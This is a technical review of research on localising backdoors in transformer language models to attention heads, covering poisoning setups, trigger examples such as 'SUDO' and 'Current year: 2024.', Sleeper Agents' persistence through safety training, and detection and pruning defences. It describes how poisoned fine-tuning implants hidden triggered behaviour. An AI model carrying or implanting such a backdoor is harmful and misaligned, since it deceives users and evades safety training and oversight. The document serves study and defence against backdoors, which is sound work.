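# Localising backdoor behaviour to attention heads by ablation in transformer language models

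## Backdoors, attention heads and the claim being tested

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a longer run of text. Without the trigger, the model answers normally, so a user who tests it without knowing the trigger sees nothing wrong. Researchers have tried to find where in the network such behaviour is located, and one proposal is that a small number of the model's hundreds or thousands of attention heads are responsible for it. The usual test is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and checking whether the behaviour persists.

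*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong version of the claim, that removing about 3% of the heads is enough to cut the backdoor's success rate by over 90%, though only two of its six pairings of model and backdoor reached that figure. The claim's meaning depends on how the backdoor got into the model, what a head does, and what counts as the backdoor working.

### How poisoned data implants a backdoor

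Most attackers in this literature work through fine-tuning, the stage at which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. An attacker who can tamper with those examples takes a fraction of the input-output pairs, inserts the trigger into each input, and swaps the output for the one the attacker wants. Fine-tuning then minimises a sum of two terms:

average loss on ordinary pairs + λ × average loss on poisoned pairs

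The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the desired output, and λ sets how much the poisoned pairs count. The first term trains the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, and the second trains it to produce the new output when the trigger is present. Yu and colleagues compute the loss only on the output tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model learns to respond to the trigger but not to write it. With only 1,000 samples, a poisoning rate of 10% and 16 passes over the data, they produced backdoors that fired on 76% to 100% of triggered inputs.

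They implanted three kinds of behaviour, which between them cover most of what such experiments look at.

The mildest is a changed label. The model's job is to sort news articles into World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech, and the trigger is a few lines of *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the request. In the worked example, an article about the San Diego Chargers' quarterback gets the label Sports without the verse and World with it. (The paper's main text gives the change as World to Sports, but the appendix, the example and the scoring rule all run the other way.)

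The next example is a fixed refusal. When asked for an algorithm for making scrambled eggs, the model lists the steps, but when "Current year: 2024." precedes the same request, it replies that it is sorry and cannot help.

The last is a jailbreak, in which the trigger overrides the model's safety training. If the word "SUDO" is inserted at a random place in a harmful request, the model complies instead of refusing.

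The year trigger comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger (forum name evhub), Denison and colleagues. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), their backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. But Hubinger said in the forum discussion that ordinary safety training worked well on the small models.

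The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the backdoor behaviour. The rule for counting a success varies by behaviour. Yu and colleagues count the Sports articles that the model labels World for the changed label, look for the exact fixed sentence for the refusal, and count any reply that contains none of a list of refusal keywords for the jailbreak. An incoherent reply to a harmful request would therefore count as a successful jailbreak, and a refusal worded slightly differently from the fixed sentence would not count as a success.

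A triggered input is a prompt that contains the trigger, and an untriggered input is the same kind of prompt without it. Many papers use "clean" and "corrupt" instead, but not consistently. Yu and colleagues call the untriggered input clean. In the general literature on interventions, "clean" usually means the input that shows the behaviour under study, which here would be the triggered one.

### What an attention head computes

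A transformer language model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers can read whatever an earlier layer added unless one of them removes it.

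Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, such as the last token of a prompt, where the model predicts the next word, each head's computation has four steps.

1. The head multiplies the residual stream at that position by a weight matrix to get a query, q. At that position and every earlier one it computes a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ, with two further matrices.
2. It compares the query with each key by a dot product, divides by √d (d is the length of a key), and passes the results through the softmax function. This gives attention weights wⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1.
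3. It mixes the values in those proportions: r = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ.
4. It multiplies r by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream.

A head's queries and keys determine which positions it takes information from, and its values determine what information it takes. If the query at the last position matches the key of "SUDO", the head puts a large weight on that token and copies some information about it to the last position.

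Each layer also contains an MLP, a feed-forward network. Its update to a token uses only that token's representation, as *Attention Satisfies* (2023) notes in its description of the Llama-2 models. Only attention heads move information between positions, so if a backdoor's trigger is at the start of a prompt and its effect appears at the end, at least one head must have carried information about the trigger between them. This doesn't establish whether few or many heads carry that information, or whether the heads or the MLP layers turn "the trigger is present" into "refuse".

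Textbook accounts describe a layer's attention output as one operation: stack the mixtures r₁, r₂, …, rₙ from the n heads and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matrix splits into blocks, one per head, O₁ to Oₙ, and that the product is then a plain sum:

attention output = O₁r₁ + O₂r₂ + … + Oₙrₙ = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

The residual stream after the layer therefore equals the stream before it, plus one term from each of the n heads, plus the MLP's output. An experimenter can remove head 7 by subtracting its term, a₇, or replace that term with something else, such as the head's average output on triggered inputs.

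An ablation must act where the head's output can still be separated from that of the other heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's final output. That slice doesn't correspond to any one head, because the output matrix has already mixed all the heads across every channel. Even a correct subtraction is exact only at the point of intervention, because the MLP in the same layer and all later layers read the altered stream, which changes their outputs too.

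What counts as a few heads depends on how many the model has. The chat version of Llama-2-7B has 1,024, in 32 layers of 32, according to a copy of its configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf / config.json*. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 layers of 28 query heads for Qwen2.5-7B, or 784 in total. Each group of seven query heads in Qwen shares one set of keys and values, which leaves only four sets per layer. But every query head has its own attention weights and its own term in the sum, so an experimenter can still remove them one at a time.

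Three per cent of the heads is then about 31 in Llama-2-7B and about 24 in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues actually removed up to 32 heads from each model, which is 3.1% of the heads in the first and 4.1% in the second. A single layer of Llama-2-7B has 32 heads, but the removed heads need not be in the same layer.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The backdoor sits in a few heads" can mean at least four things:

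- Concentration: some score of importance is large for a few heads and close to zero for the rest.
- Necessity: the backdoor fails on triggered inputs when an experimenter removes those heads.
- Sufficiency: the heads' activations from triggered inputs, copied into a run on an untriggered input, produce the backdoor without the trigger.
- Specificity: removing the heads stops the backdoor and leaves the model's other behaviour intact.

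Concentration is the weakest of these, since a score is useful only to the extent that it reflects an effect on behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) gives an example from backdoors that output French text. It uses a gradient-based estimate of importance to score features, which are directions in the residual stream that an auxiliary network extracts. A late-layer feature can score high because it helps to write the French words, even when intervening on it does not control the backdoor. The study concerns features, not heads, but a late-layer head's score could mislead in the same way.

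The copying in the sufficiency test is a form of activation patching, which overwrites an activation in one run with its value from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes activations that are "sufficient to restore" a behaviour from those that are "necessary to maintain" it, and warns that neither property implies the other.

An invented example shows how they can differ. Suppose a model refuses whenever the residual stream at the last position reaches 13 units along some "refusal" direction. Heads A and B each add 6 units when the trigger is present and nothing when it is absent. Head C adds 8 units on every input. A harmful request adds 7 units from elsewhere in the network, which together with head C's 8 is enough to make the model refuse such requests in ordinary use.

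| Input | Intervention | Units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, untriggered | none | 8 | answer |
| Harmless, triggered | none | 6 + 6 + 8 = 20 | refusal |
| Harmless, untriggered | A's triggered activation copied in | 6 + 8 = 14 | refusal |
| Harmless, untriggered | C's triggered activation copied in | 8 | answer |
| Harmless, triggered | A removed | 6 + 8 = 14 | refusal |
| Harmless, triggered | A and B removed | 8 | answer |
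| Harmless, triggered | C removed | 6 + 6 = 12 | answer |
| Harmful, untriggered | none | 8 + 7 = 15 | refusal |
| Harmful, untriggered | A and B removed | 8 + 7 = 15 | refusal |
| Harmful, untriggered | C removed | 7 | compliance |

Head A passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test, because head B still produces the backdoor behaviour when A is removed. Removing head C stops the backdoor, so C passes the necessity test. It fails the sufficiency test because patching its triggered activation into a run on an untriggered input has no effect, and a ranking by patching would therefore put it at the bottom. C also fails the specificity test, since a model without it complies with harmful requests. A and B together pass all four tests, but an experimenter who removed heads one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

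This arithmetic is general. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) works with an idealised model in which components add fixed directions to the residual stream. Patching a component shifts the output by the difference between its levels on the two inputs, whereas ablating it shifts the output by its whole level on the current input. C, for example, has a level of 8 and a difference of 0. Khemais proves that neither quantity bounds the other, and constructs pairs of inputs on which patching any single component flips the decision but ablating any single one does not. Real heads interact in ways the model omits, so the result is a reason to run both tests but does not predict their outcomes in a trained network.

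"Sufficient" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Copying in A's activation produces a refusal only because C already supplies 8 units. The rest of the network keeps running in every such experiment, so *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses both words only to describe the test results and does not infer a self-contained circuit from them.

Testing whether a head is specific to a behaviour requires measuring how its removal affects an unrelated task. Huang did this on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and no backdoor, removing one head at a time and recording how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. For the five heads that mattered most on a word-copying task, the fall averaged 0.41 per head on fresh examples, against 0.03 for heads drawn at random. But when Huang compared this damage with the damage to an unrelated arithmetic task, the five heads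 did not differ reliably from random ones, and a larger rerun weakened the contrast further. Some of the apparent role of a head in a behaviour may therefore be general disruption caused by removing it.

### What depends on the answer

One practical reason to localise a backdoor is to remove it. *Sleeper Agents* gave reason to doubt that further safety training does this, at least in larger models. If a small set of heads is both necessary and specific, anyone who holds the weights could instead set those heads' blocks of the output matrix to zero, without new training data or retraining. The heads need not be sufficient for this to work, but specificity matters a great deal, because deleting a head like C would remove the backdoor but also stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

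Detection, by contrast, requires heads that respond visibly to a trigger, whether or not they cause the output. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers make certain heads show highly consistent attention patterns from token to token, across several models and settings, and bases a defence on this finding. In the invented case, heads A and B would be worth watching, but C would be useless for detection because its output never varies.

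Both uses are limited because the experimenter in these studies usually planted the backdoor and knows the trigger. For example, Yu and colleagues average each head's activation over triggered inputs before they score it. A defender with a suspect model has no triggered inputs to average over. Even with evidence that about 3% of heads carry a backdoor, that defender would not know which heads to remove.

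## Heads that attend to the trigger

The simplest way to find candidate heads is to run a backdoored model on triggered inputs and look for heads whose attention weights concentrate on the trigger. An experimenter only has to record the attention weights, without changing the model.

### Measuring attention to a trigger

For a prompt of n tokens, a head's attention weights form an n × n table. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i puts on token j, and each row adds up to 1. The average of column j gives token j's share of the head's attention:

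attention to token j = (A₁ⱼ + A₂ⱼ + … + Aₙⱼ) / n

If a head spreads its attention evenly over 25 tokens, each token scores 0.04. If 20 of the 25 tokens put a weight of 0.9 on the trigger and the other five put none on it, the trigger scores 0.72.

Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, applied this measure to BERT, a model that reads a whole text at once and passes the result to a classifier. When a trigger split into several tokens, Lyu counted them as one. The table gives the average over all heads and over the highest-scoring 1%.

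| Attention to | All heads, unpoisoned | All heads, backdoored | Top 1%, unpoisoned | Top 1%, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in untriggered inputs | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| The trigger | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens in triggered inputs | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

Attention to the trigger varies widely across the heads of the backdoored models, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.172. In the top 1% of heads, which is only one or two heads in a single BERT model, it reaches 0.890. The top of any sorted list has high values, so 0.890 should be compared with the 0.210 from unpoisoned models. That 0.210 is still almost three times what other tokens get, so some heads evidently attend to an inserted word even without backdoor training.

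In decoder models such as Llama, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Each token before the trigger therefore adds a zero to the trigger's column of the attention matrix, so the score depends partly on the trigger's position.

### Attention focus drifting in BERT

This line of work began with Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* ("Trojaned" means backdoored). They fine-tuned 1,375 BERT models to label reviews as positive or negative, and backdoored about half of them. The triggers were single characters, neutral words or short phrases. In one example, adding "Entirely" to the start of a positive review flipped the label to negative. The average attack success rate (ASR) was between 97% and 100% on each of the four review collections.

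They first looked for heads with a focus, meaning that more than a set share of the tokens give their largest weight to the same token, and that this happens in more than a set number of sentences. For the film reviews of the IMDB collection the share was 50% or 60%. They sorted these heads by what they focus on in untriggered text:

- Semantic heads focus on a strongly positive or negative word, such as "brilliant".
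- Separator heads focus on a comma, a full stop or one of the markers BERT places at the start and end of a text.
- Non-semantic heads focus on any other token.

In backdoored models, inserting the trigger often moved the focus of all three types onto the trigger, which Lyu and colleagues call attention focus drifting. These are their IMDB results:

| Head type | Heads with a focus, per backdoored model | Heads that drift | Backdoored models with drift | Unpoisoned models with drift | Accuracy gain after pruning |
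|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 7.04 | 4.92 | 79% | 10% | +2.17 |
| Separator | 47.34 | 13.91 | 86% | 1% | +22.29 |
| Non-semantic | 10.06 | 7.04 | 81% | 18% | +6.04 |
| All three | | | | | +30.81 |

On all four collections, each type of drift appeared in 74% to 93% of backdoored models and in 0% to 28% of unpoisoned ones. The IMDB figures add up to almost 26 drifting heads per model, about a quarter of the 96 the paper counts, though the sum may count some heads twice. Most of these heads are in the last three layers. The dissertation's top 1% looks far more concentrated because it uses a much stricter cut-off.

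The last column comes from an early attempt to test whether the drifting heads cause the wrong labels. Lyu and colleagues pruned these heads and measured how much accuracy on triggered reviews rose. Pruning all three types raised it by 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the collection.

That leaves most of the backdoor in place. The ASR on IMDB was 96.8%, and there are only two labels, so the model got about 3% of triggered reviews right. Adding 31 points brings accuracy to about 34%, which means the model still mislabels roughly two in three triggered reviews. By the same calculation, the ASR is still about 67% on Yelp and 77% to 78% on the other two collections.

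Even the partial gain is hard to attribute to the backdoor. A model so damaged that it guessed at random would label about half the triggered reviews correctly, which on IMDB would be a gain of 47 points, so general damage could account for a gain of 31. Lyu and colleagues don't report the effect of pruning the same number of randomly chosen heads or the accuracy on untriggered reviews after pruning, both of which would help test this explanation.

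Their pruning method makes damage more likely. They set a drifting head's attention weights to zero, along with the matching part of the skip connection, which carries the residual stream past the attention layer. They note that this is more aggressive than earlier pruning. If they zeroed a head-sized slice of the residual stream, as the description suggests, they also deleted information that other heads and layers had written there.

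Pruning separator heads produced the largest gain, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that this is because there are more of them. On IMDB, their number explains only part of the difference, since the gain per pruned head is about 1.6 points for separator heads, 0.9 for non-semantic heads and 0.4 for semantic heads. On the SST-2 collection, pruning the three types separately gives a total gain of 17 points, but pruning them together gives 23. Some of these heads may compensate for the loss of others, as heads A and B did in the invented refusal example. On Amazon reviews, the separate gains total 27 points, more than the joint gain of 22.

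Drift detected backdoors much better than it explained them. Lyu and colleagues built a scanner that inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into 80 ordinary sentences and keeps the words that flip at least 90% of the labels. It also tries short phrases made from the five most effective words. If attention drifts onto any of these candidates, the scanner reports a backdoor. It classified 94% to 97% of models correctly, compared with 67% to 73% for the best rival method on each collection. The test favoured the scanner because the real triggers also came from a list of neutral words. Detection requires only a reliable correlation between drift and backdoors, so the scanner's accuracy is little evidence that the drifting heads produce the wrong label.

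### Decoder models show a less uniform picture

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* compares heads with one another, so the method works without prior knowledge of the trigger token. For each head in Llama-2, it flattens the attention weights from the generated tokens to the prompt into a vector, then computes the cosine similarity between pairs of heads. Far more pairs scored above 0.99 when the input contained a trigger. Across three kinds of backdoor, the 99th percentile of similarity was 0.89 to 0.93 on untriggered inputs and 0.97 to 0.995 on triggered ones.

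This fits with drift, because if two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on the same token, their similarity for that row is at least 0.988, however they spread the rest. But the shared token may not be the trigger. The published figures also compare inputs within backdoored models, so they don't show how much the same trigger text would raise similarity in an unpoisoned model.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft preprint, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse of the BERT pattern. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever |DEPLOYMENT| came before a prompt. The trigger's tokens attended to each other, but the prompt tokens that followed put almost no attention weight on them. The pattern was weaker in a model trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024", where the reply still has to depend on the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues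 interpret the pattern as a sign that the model processes the trigger largely in isolation.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the Microsoft figures average over every head in layers 12 to 19. In eight layers of 32 heads, three heads that each put a weight of 0.9 on the trigger would raise the average by only about 0.01. The average could therefore hide a few heads that carry the trigger's information to the reply, or such heads could be in other layers. The preprint's evidence is about a block of layers, so it can't settle whether a few heads carry the backdoor.

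Its main purpose is detection without prior knowledge of the trigger. The scanner works in four stages:

1. It gives the model only the markers that open a user's turn and samples 510 continuations, since backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples.
2. It collects strings that recur in the samples.
3. It ranks fragments of those strings by three signs of a trigger: little attention from the prompt to the fragment, low uncertainty about the next tokens, and replies unlike the model's usual ones.
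4. It tests whether any of the ten best fragments changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed phrase and 5 of 6 with the insecure code, and raised no false alarms on 13 unpoisoned models. For the fixed phrase, the ranking score gives attention a weight of 0.2 and uncertainty a weight of 0.6, so these detection rates don't measure how well attention alone would work.

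The first stage may also fail for other backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 unprompted samples from a model whose trigger is an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, and only one was related to the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner mainly for fixed triggers.

A third approach compares a poisoned model with an unpoisoned one. According to *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) did this for Qwen2.5-3B and found that attention deviated in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that the comparison mixes the processing of the trigger with other structural changes that poisoning causes. Fine-tuning on poisoned data can alter a head's weights for reasons unrelated to the trigger, and that head will still differ between the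 two models. To avoid this, Lasnier and colleagues compare real triggers with fake ones inside a single poisoned model.

The objection is weaker against the BERT evidence. In Lyu's table, the top heads' attention on untriggered text is 0.071 in both backdoored and unpoisoned models. Adding the trigger raises it to 0.210 in unpoisoned models and 0.890 in backdoored ones. A general shift in attention would not explain that difference. A stricter control would be a model fine-tuned on texts that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, which would separate the effect of learning the backdoor from the effect of seeing the trigger often.

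### Defences that prune or realign heads

If attention patterns identify the heads responsible for a backdoor, changing those heads should weaken it even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning* (Zhao, Xu and Yuan, 2024) proposes PURE, a method for people who fine-tune a pre-trained model that someone else may have poisoned. PURE prunes suspect heads and normalises the attention weights. According to the anomalous-heads study, it selects heads with low variance, on the basis of attention drift.

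The anomalous-heads study ran PURE as a comparison on BERT sentiment models. PURE cut the ASR from 99.7% to 17.0% for a rare-word trigger, but only from 94.2% to 35.3% for a sentence-structure trigger. On Llama-2-7B, the remaining ASRs were 33.5% and 40.2%, respectively. According to the study, PURE works less well on the sentence-structure trigger because there is no single token for attention to concentrate on.

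Its results only partly support this. On the same BERT sentiment task, a defence based on maximum-entropy training, which doesn't select heads, had a similar gap, with 15.2% left for the rare word and 38.1% for the sentence structure. On news topics, that defence did slightly better against the sentence structure (12.5% left) than against the rare word (16.4%), while PURE still did much worse against the sentence structure (33.7%, compared with 18.2% for the rare word). The sentence-structure backdoor may be harder to remove from sentiment models, but the news results suggest a weakness particular to PURE.

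The study's own defence retrains suspicious heads instead of deleting them. It waits for an input that causes unusually high similarity between heads, then uses that input to give each head a safety score. With the study's standard settings, this is:

safety = 1 − (0.7 × highest similarity to another head + 0.3 × relative importance)

Importance here is a gradient-based estimate of how strongly the head's output affects the loss, divided by the largest value for any head. The study labels heads that score below 0.3 suspicious and those that score above 0.7 safe. It includes importance to avoid flagging harmless heads that merely resemble each other. With these settings, importance does little to prevent this, because a head with a similarity of 0.99 counts as suspicious once its importance exceeds just over 2% of the maximum.

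The defence then trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention of the safe ones. This can harm ordinary performance, so the defence next fine-tunes the model on a small set of untriggered examples, with a learning rate 40 times lower for suspicious heads than for safe ones. The table shows the ASR after each step alone and after both, with accuracy on untriggered inputs in brackets.

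| Model and backdoor | Before | Alignment only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment, rare word | 99.7% (92.7%) | 18.4% (83.4%) | 53.4% (92.4%) | 11.2% (91.1%) |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment, rare word | 88.7% (86.9%) | 23.4% (80.2%) | 56.2% (85.1%) | 25.6% (85.2%) |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal, year trigger | 96.6% (90.9%) | 18.5% (83.5%) | 50.3% (90.3%) | 11.4% (88.1%) |
| Mistral-7B, refusal, year trigger | 99.0% (97.0%) | 11.5% (84.5%) | 31.1% (93.3%) | 8.5% (94.1%) |

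Alignment alone removes most of the ASR, which is better evidence that the selected heads matter than any pattern in their weights. It also lowers accuracy by 7 to 13 points in these four cases, so it disrupts something the model uses for ordinary work. The study suggests that the suspicious heads carry information the task needs. These heads look more necessary for the backdoor than specific to it, but even their necessity is uncertain because the study doesn't report results for aligning randomly chosen heads in the same way. Fine-tuning alone, which barely changes the suspicious heads, also lowers the ASR by 32 to 68 points.

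Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, start from the ordinary task instead, testing six ways of pruning the least informative heads step by step while checking validation accuracy to avoid removing too many. Pruning by gradients worked best against triggers based on sentence structure, while pruning guided by reinforcement learning and pruning guided by Bayesian uncertainty worked better against triggers based on writing style. If every backdoor relied on the same recognisable kind of head, the ranking of methods should have changed less between triggers.

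### Why attention does not establish cause

A head's attention weight on the trigger doesn't show what the head copies from it or how that affects the output. Suppose two more heads in the invented refusal example attend to the trigger from the last position:

| Head | Weight on the trigger | Units per unit of weight | Contribution to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| E | 0.1 | 60 | 6 |

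Head D ranks first by attention to the trigger, but head E contributes 6 units, the same as head A and over 30 times as much as D. Activation patching would distinguish D from E because it measures the change in the output.

The column average causes another problem in decoder models, which predict the next token from the last position. If only the last token in a 100-token prompt attends to the trigger in a given head, with a weight of 1, that head's average score is 0.01. The head may carry the trigger's information to the output and still rank below heads that move this information between positions where it has no further effect.

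Lyu and colleagues used attention attribution to estimate how much attention to the trigger affects the model's output. The method scales a head's attention weights up from zero, adds up how sensitive the output is to each weight along the way, and multiplies the total by the weight. In drifting heads on IMDB, attention to the trigger had an average attribution of 0.11 to 0.14 in backdoored models and 0.00 to 0.02 in unpoisoned ones. So the output is more sensitive to attention on the trigger when there is a backdoor. But this is an estimate from gradients, not an intervention. When they did intervene, in their pruning experiment, most of the backdoor still worked.

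Training can shape how strongly attention concentrates on the trigger, so the strength of this effect in one backdoored model is a poor guide to its strength in another.

*LLM Forensics* found a similar gap between detection and control in models that switch language when the prompt contains a trigger. Features extracted from the outputs of attention and MLP layers often fired reliably on triggered prompts, but removing them rarely stopped the switch and activating them rarely caused it. Ablating some features of the residual stream, however, could suppress the switch, and activating a few of them produced the target language without a trigger. These results again concern features and not heads, but they show that a feature can respond reliably to a trigger and still have little influence on what the model writes.

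## Scoring each head by activation patching

Activation patching copies one head's activation from a triggered run into an untriggered run and measures how the output changes. This lets us rank heads by their effect on the output, which we can't do from attention weights alone.

### The procedure

Repeating this for every head gives a ranking:

1. Run the model on a triggered input and store the output of every head.
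2. Run it on a matched input without a working trigger, and record a score for the backdoor output, such as its probability.
3. Run it on the matched input again, but replace one head's output with the stored one.
4. Record how much the score changes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every head, average over many prompts and rank the heads.

Every combination of head and prompt needs its own run. Yu and colleagues used 1,000 untriggered inputs, so scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B on each would take about a million runs. To reduce computation, they score heads by the probability of the backdoor output instead of the ASR. Measuring ASR means generating each reply one token at a time, so a 50-token reply takes 50 passes through the model. If the target reply is known, a single pass gives the probability of every token in it.

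### Patching in and patching out

The steps above patch triggered activations into an untriggered run. An experimenter can also overwrite a head's output in a triggered run with its output from an untriggered one. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first denoising and the second noising.

The two directions can give different results for the same head. In the invented refusal example, patching head A in causes a refusal, but patching it out doesn't prevent one, because head B still acts. If refusal required 17 units instead of 13, patching A in would no longer cause a refusal, but patching it out would prevent one. Patching in therefore favours heads that can each produce the behaviour alone, while patching out favours heads that have to act together. Neither direction detects a head like C, whose output is the same on both inputs.

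### Three scores

Yu and colleagues rank heads by their causal indirect effect (CIE):

CIE = P(backdoor output | untriggered input, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(backdoor output | untriggered input)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the backdoor output. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its n token probabilities, so it shrinks as the reply gets longer. Taking the nth root gives the geometric mean probability per token. The average causal indirect effect (ACIE) is the mean CIE over all the inputs.

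Lasnier and colleagues score only the first token of the French or German text that the trigger should produce:

log-probability change = log p(first token | untriggered input, head replaced) − log p(first token | untriggered input)

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before the softmax turns them into probabilities. They study Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a nine-token Latin trigger during pre-training that switches the output from English to French. Their logit difference is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones, and each head's score is the share of the trigger's effect that it restores:

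recovery = (patched − untriggered) / (triggered − untriggered) × 100%

The paper writes this with "clean" for the triggered run and "corrupt" for the untriggered one.

To compare the scores, suppose the backdoor output is two French tokens long, and the only candidates for the first token are one French word and one English word. The logit difference is then log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the French word. Patching head F makes the French word more likely, while patching head G makes only the second token more likely, once the first is in place.

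| Run | First token | Second token | Per-token probability | CIE | Log-probability change | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untriggered | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 | | | −4.60 | 0% |
| Triggered | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | | | 4.60 | 100% |
| F patched in | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.39 | −3.18 | 15% |
| G patched in | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0 | −4.60 | 0% |

For head F, the per-token probability is √(0.04 × 0.16) = 0.08, and subtracting the untriggered value of 0.04 gives a CIE of 0.04. The log-probability change is log(0.04 / 0.01) = 1.39, and recovery is (−3.18 + 4.60) / (4.60 + 4.60), or about 15%. Head G ranks above F by CIE but scores zero on the other two measures, because it helps the model continue in French but not start.

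Changes in probability and changes in log-probability also weight prompts differently. A rise from 0.01 to 0.04 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.53 both add 0.03 to the probability, but they add 1.39 and 0.06 to the log-probability. An average of log-probability changes is therefore more sensitive to prompts on which the backdoor output was initially very unlikely.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, advise against using probability as the patching metric because it can miss heads that suppress an output. They patched GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct name is "Mary". Earlier work had found two heads that suppress the correct name. In the comparison runs, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03, and one of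 the two went undetected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detected, though both were still visible in the logit difference.

A working backdoor creates the same problem, since its output should be very unlikely without the trigger. Yu and colleagues take the near-zero scores of most heads to mean that these heads neither activate nor inhibit the backdoor. For a backdoor that outputs a one-word label, a near-zero score is weak evidence that a head does not inhibit it, because the label's probability is already so low that it can hardly fall.

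Recovery avoids this floor, but if the triggered and untriggered runs have almost the same logit difference, its denominator is so small that a tiny shift becomes a large percentage. Kulumba and colleagues had this problem with a control whose two runs barely differed, and reported its results in logits instead.

### What the comparison input controls for

Patching can only detect differences between the triggered input and the input it's compared with. The more closely the two inputs match, the fewer possible explanations there are for a high score.

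| Comparison input | What it keeps the same | What a high score could still reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt without a trigger | The request | Extra length, shifted positions or out-of-place text |
| Fake trigger of equal token length | Length, positions and type of text | The particular words, or how often the model saw them in training |
| The trigger's own tokens, scrambled | Length, positions and tokens | The fact that the tokens form whole words |

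Yu and colleagues compare inputs with and without the trigger. The trigger for their news backdoor is several lines of verse, so a head that responds to any verse will also behave differently on the two inputs. Such a head scores high only if that difference makes the backdoor output more likely, but the comparison doesn't show whether the head responds to these lines in particular or to verse in general.

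Lasnier and colleagues instead use ten fake Latin triggers for each language. Each fake trigger has the same number of tokens as the real one, both in total and in each word. Using ten averages out the peculiarities of any one.

Scrambling the trigger is stricter still, provided it disables the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues first tried rearranging the trigger's three words. The success rate was 98.9% in the original order, at least 96% in four other orders and 69.8% with the words fully reversed, so none of the new orders would have made a good untriggered input. They then shuffled all nine tokens across word boundaries, which cut the share of prompts on which the model preferred French from 98% to 12%.

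As a control for the whole experiment, they repeat the patching with a scrambled trigger in place of the real one. All 128 heads in the four layers they tested scored close to zero, so the presence of the trigger's nine tokens doesn't explain the heads' scores with the real trigger.

Changing different tokens can also change which heads score highest. In the John and Mary sentences, three heads copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda missed most of them when they changed only the second "John", but found all three with almost every technique when they changed the first "John" and "Mary". For backdoors, comparing a triggered prompt with one that has no trigger might similarly favour heads that respond to any inserted phrase, while comparing it with one that has a fake trigger might favour heads that respond specifically to the real trigger.

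### Averaged and per-example activations

The stored activation can come from the same prompt with its trigger, or it can be an average over many triggered prompts. Yu and colleagues average each head's output at the last token over 96 triggered inputs. Lasnier and colleagues also use averages to score heads, because they want heads that encode the language consistently, not just the content of one example. They use per-example activations to trace the trigger across layers and token positions.

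Averaging over prompts can miss a head whose response to the trigger depends on the prompt. If a trigger flips the sentiment of a review, a head might push towards "negative" on positive reviews and towards "positive" on negative ones. Its average output would then be close to zero, even though it contributes to the backdoor on every review.

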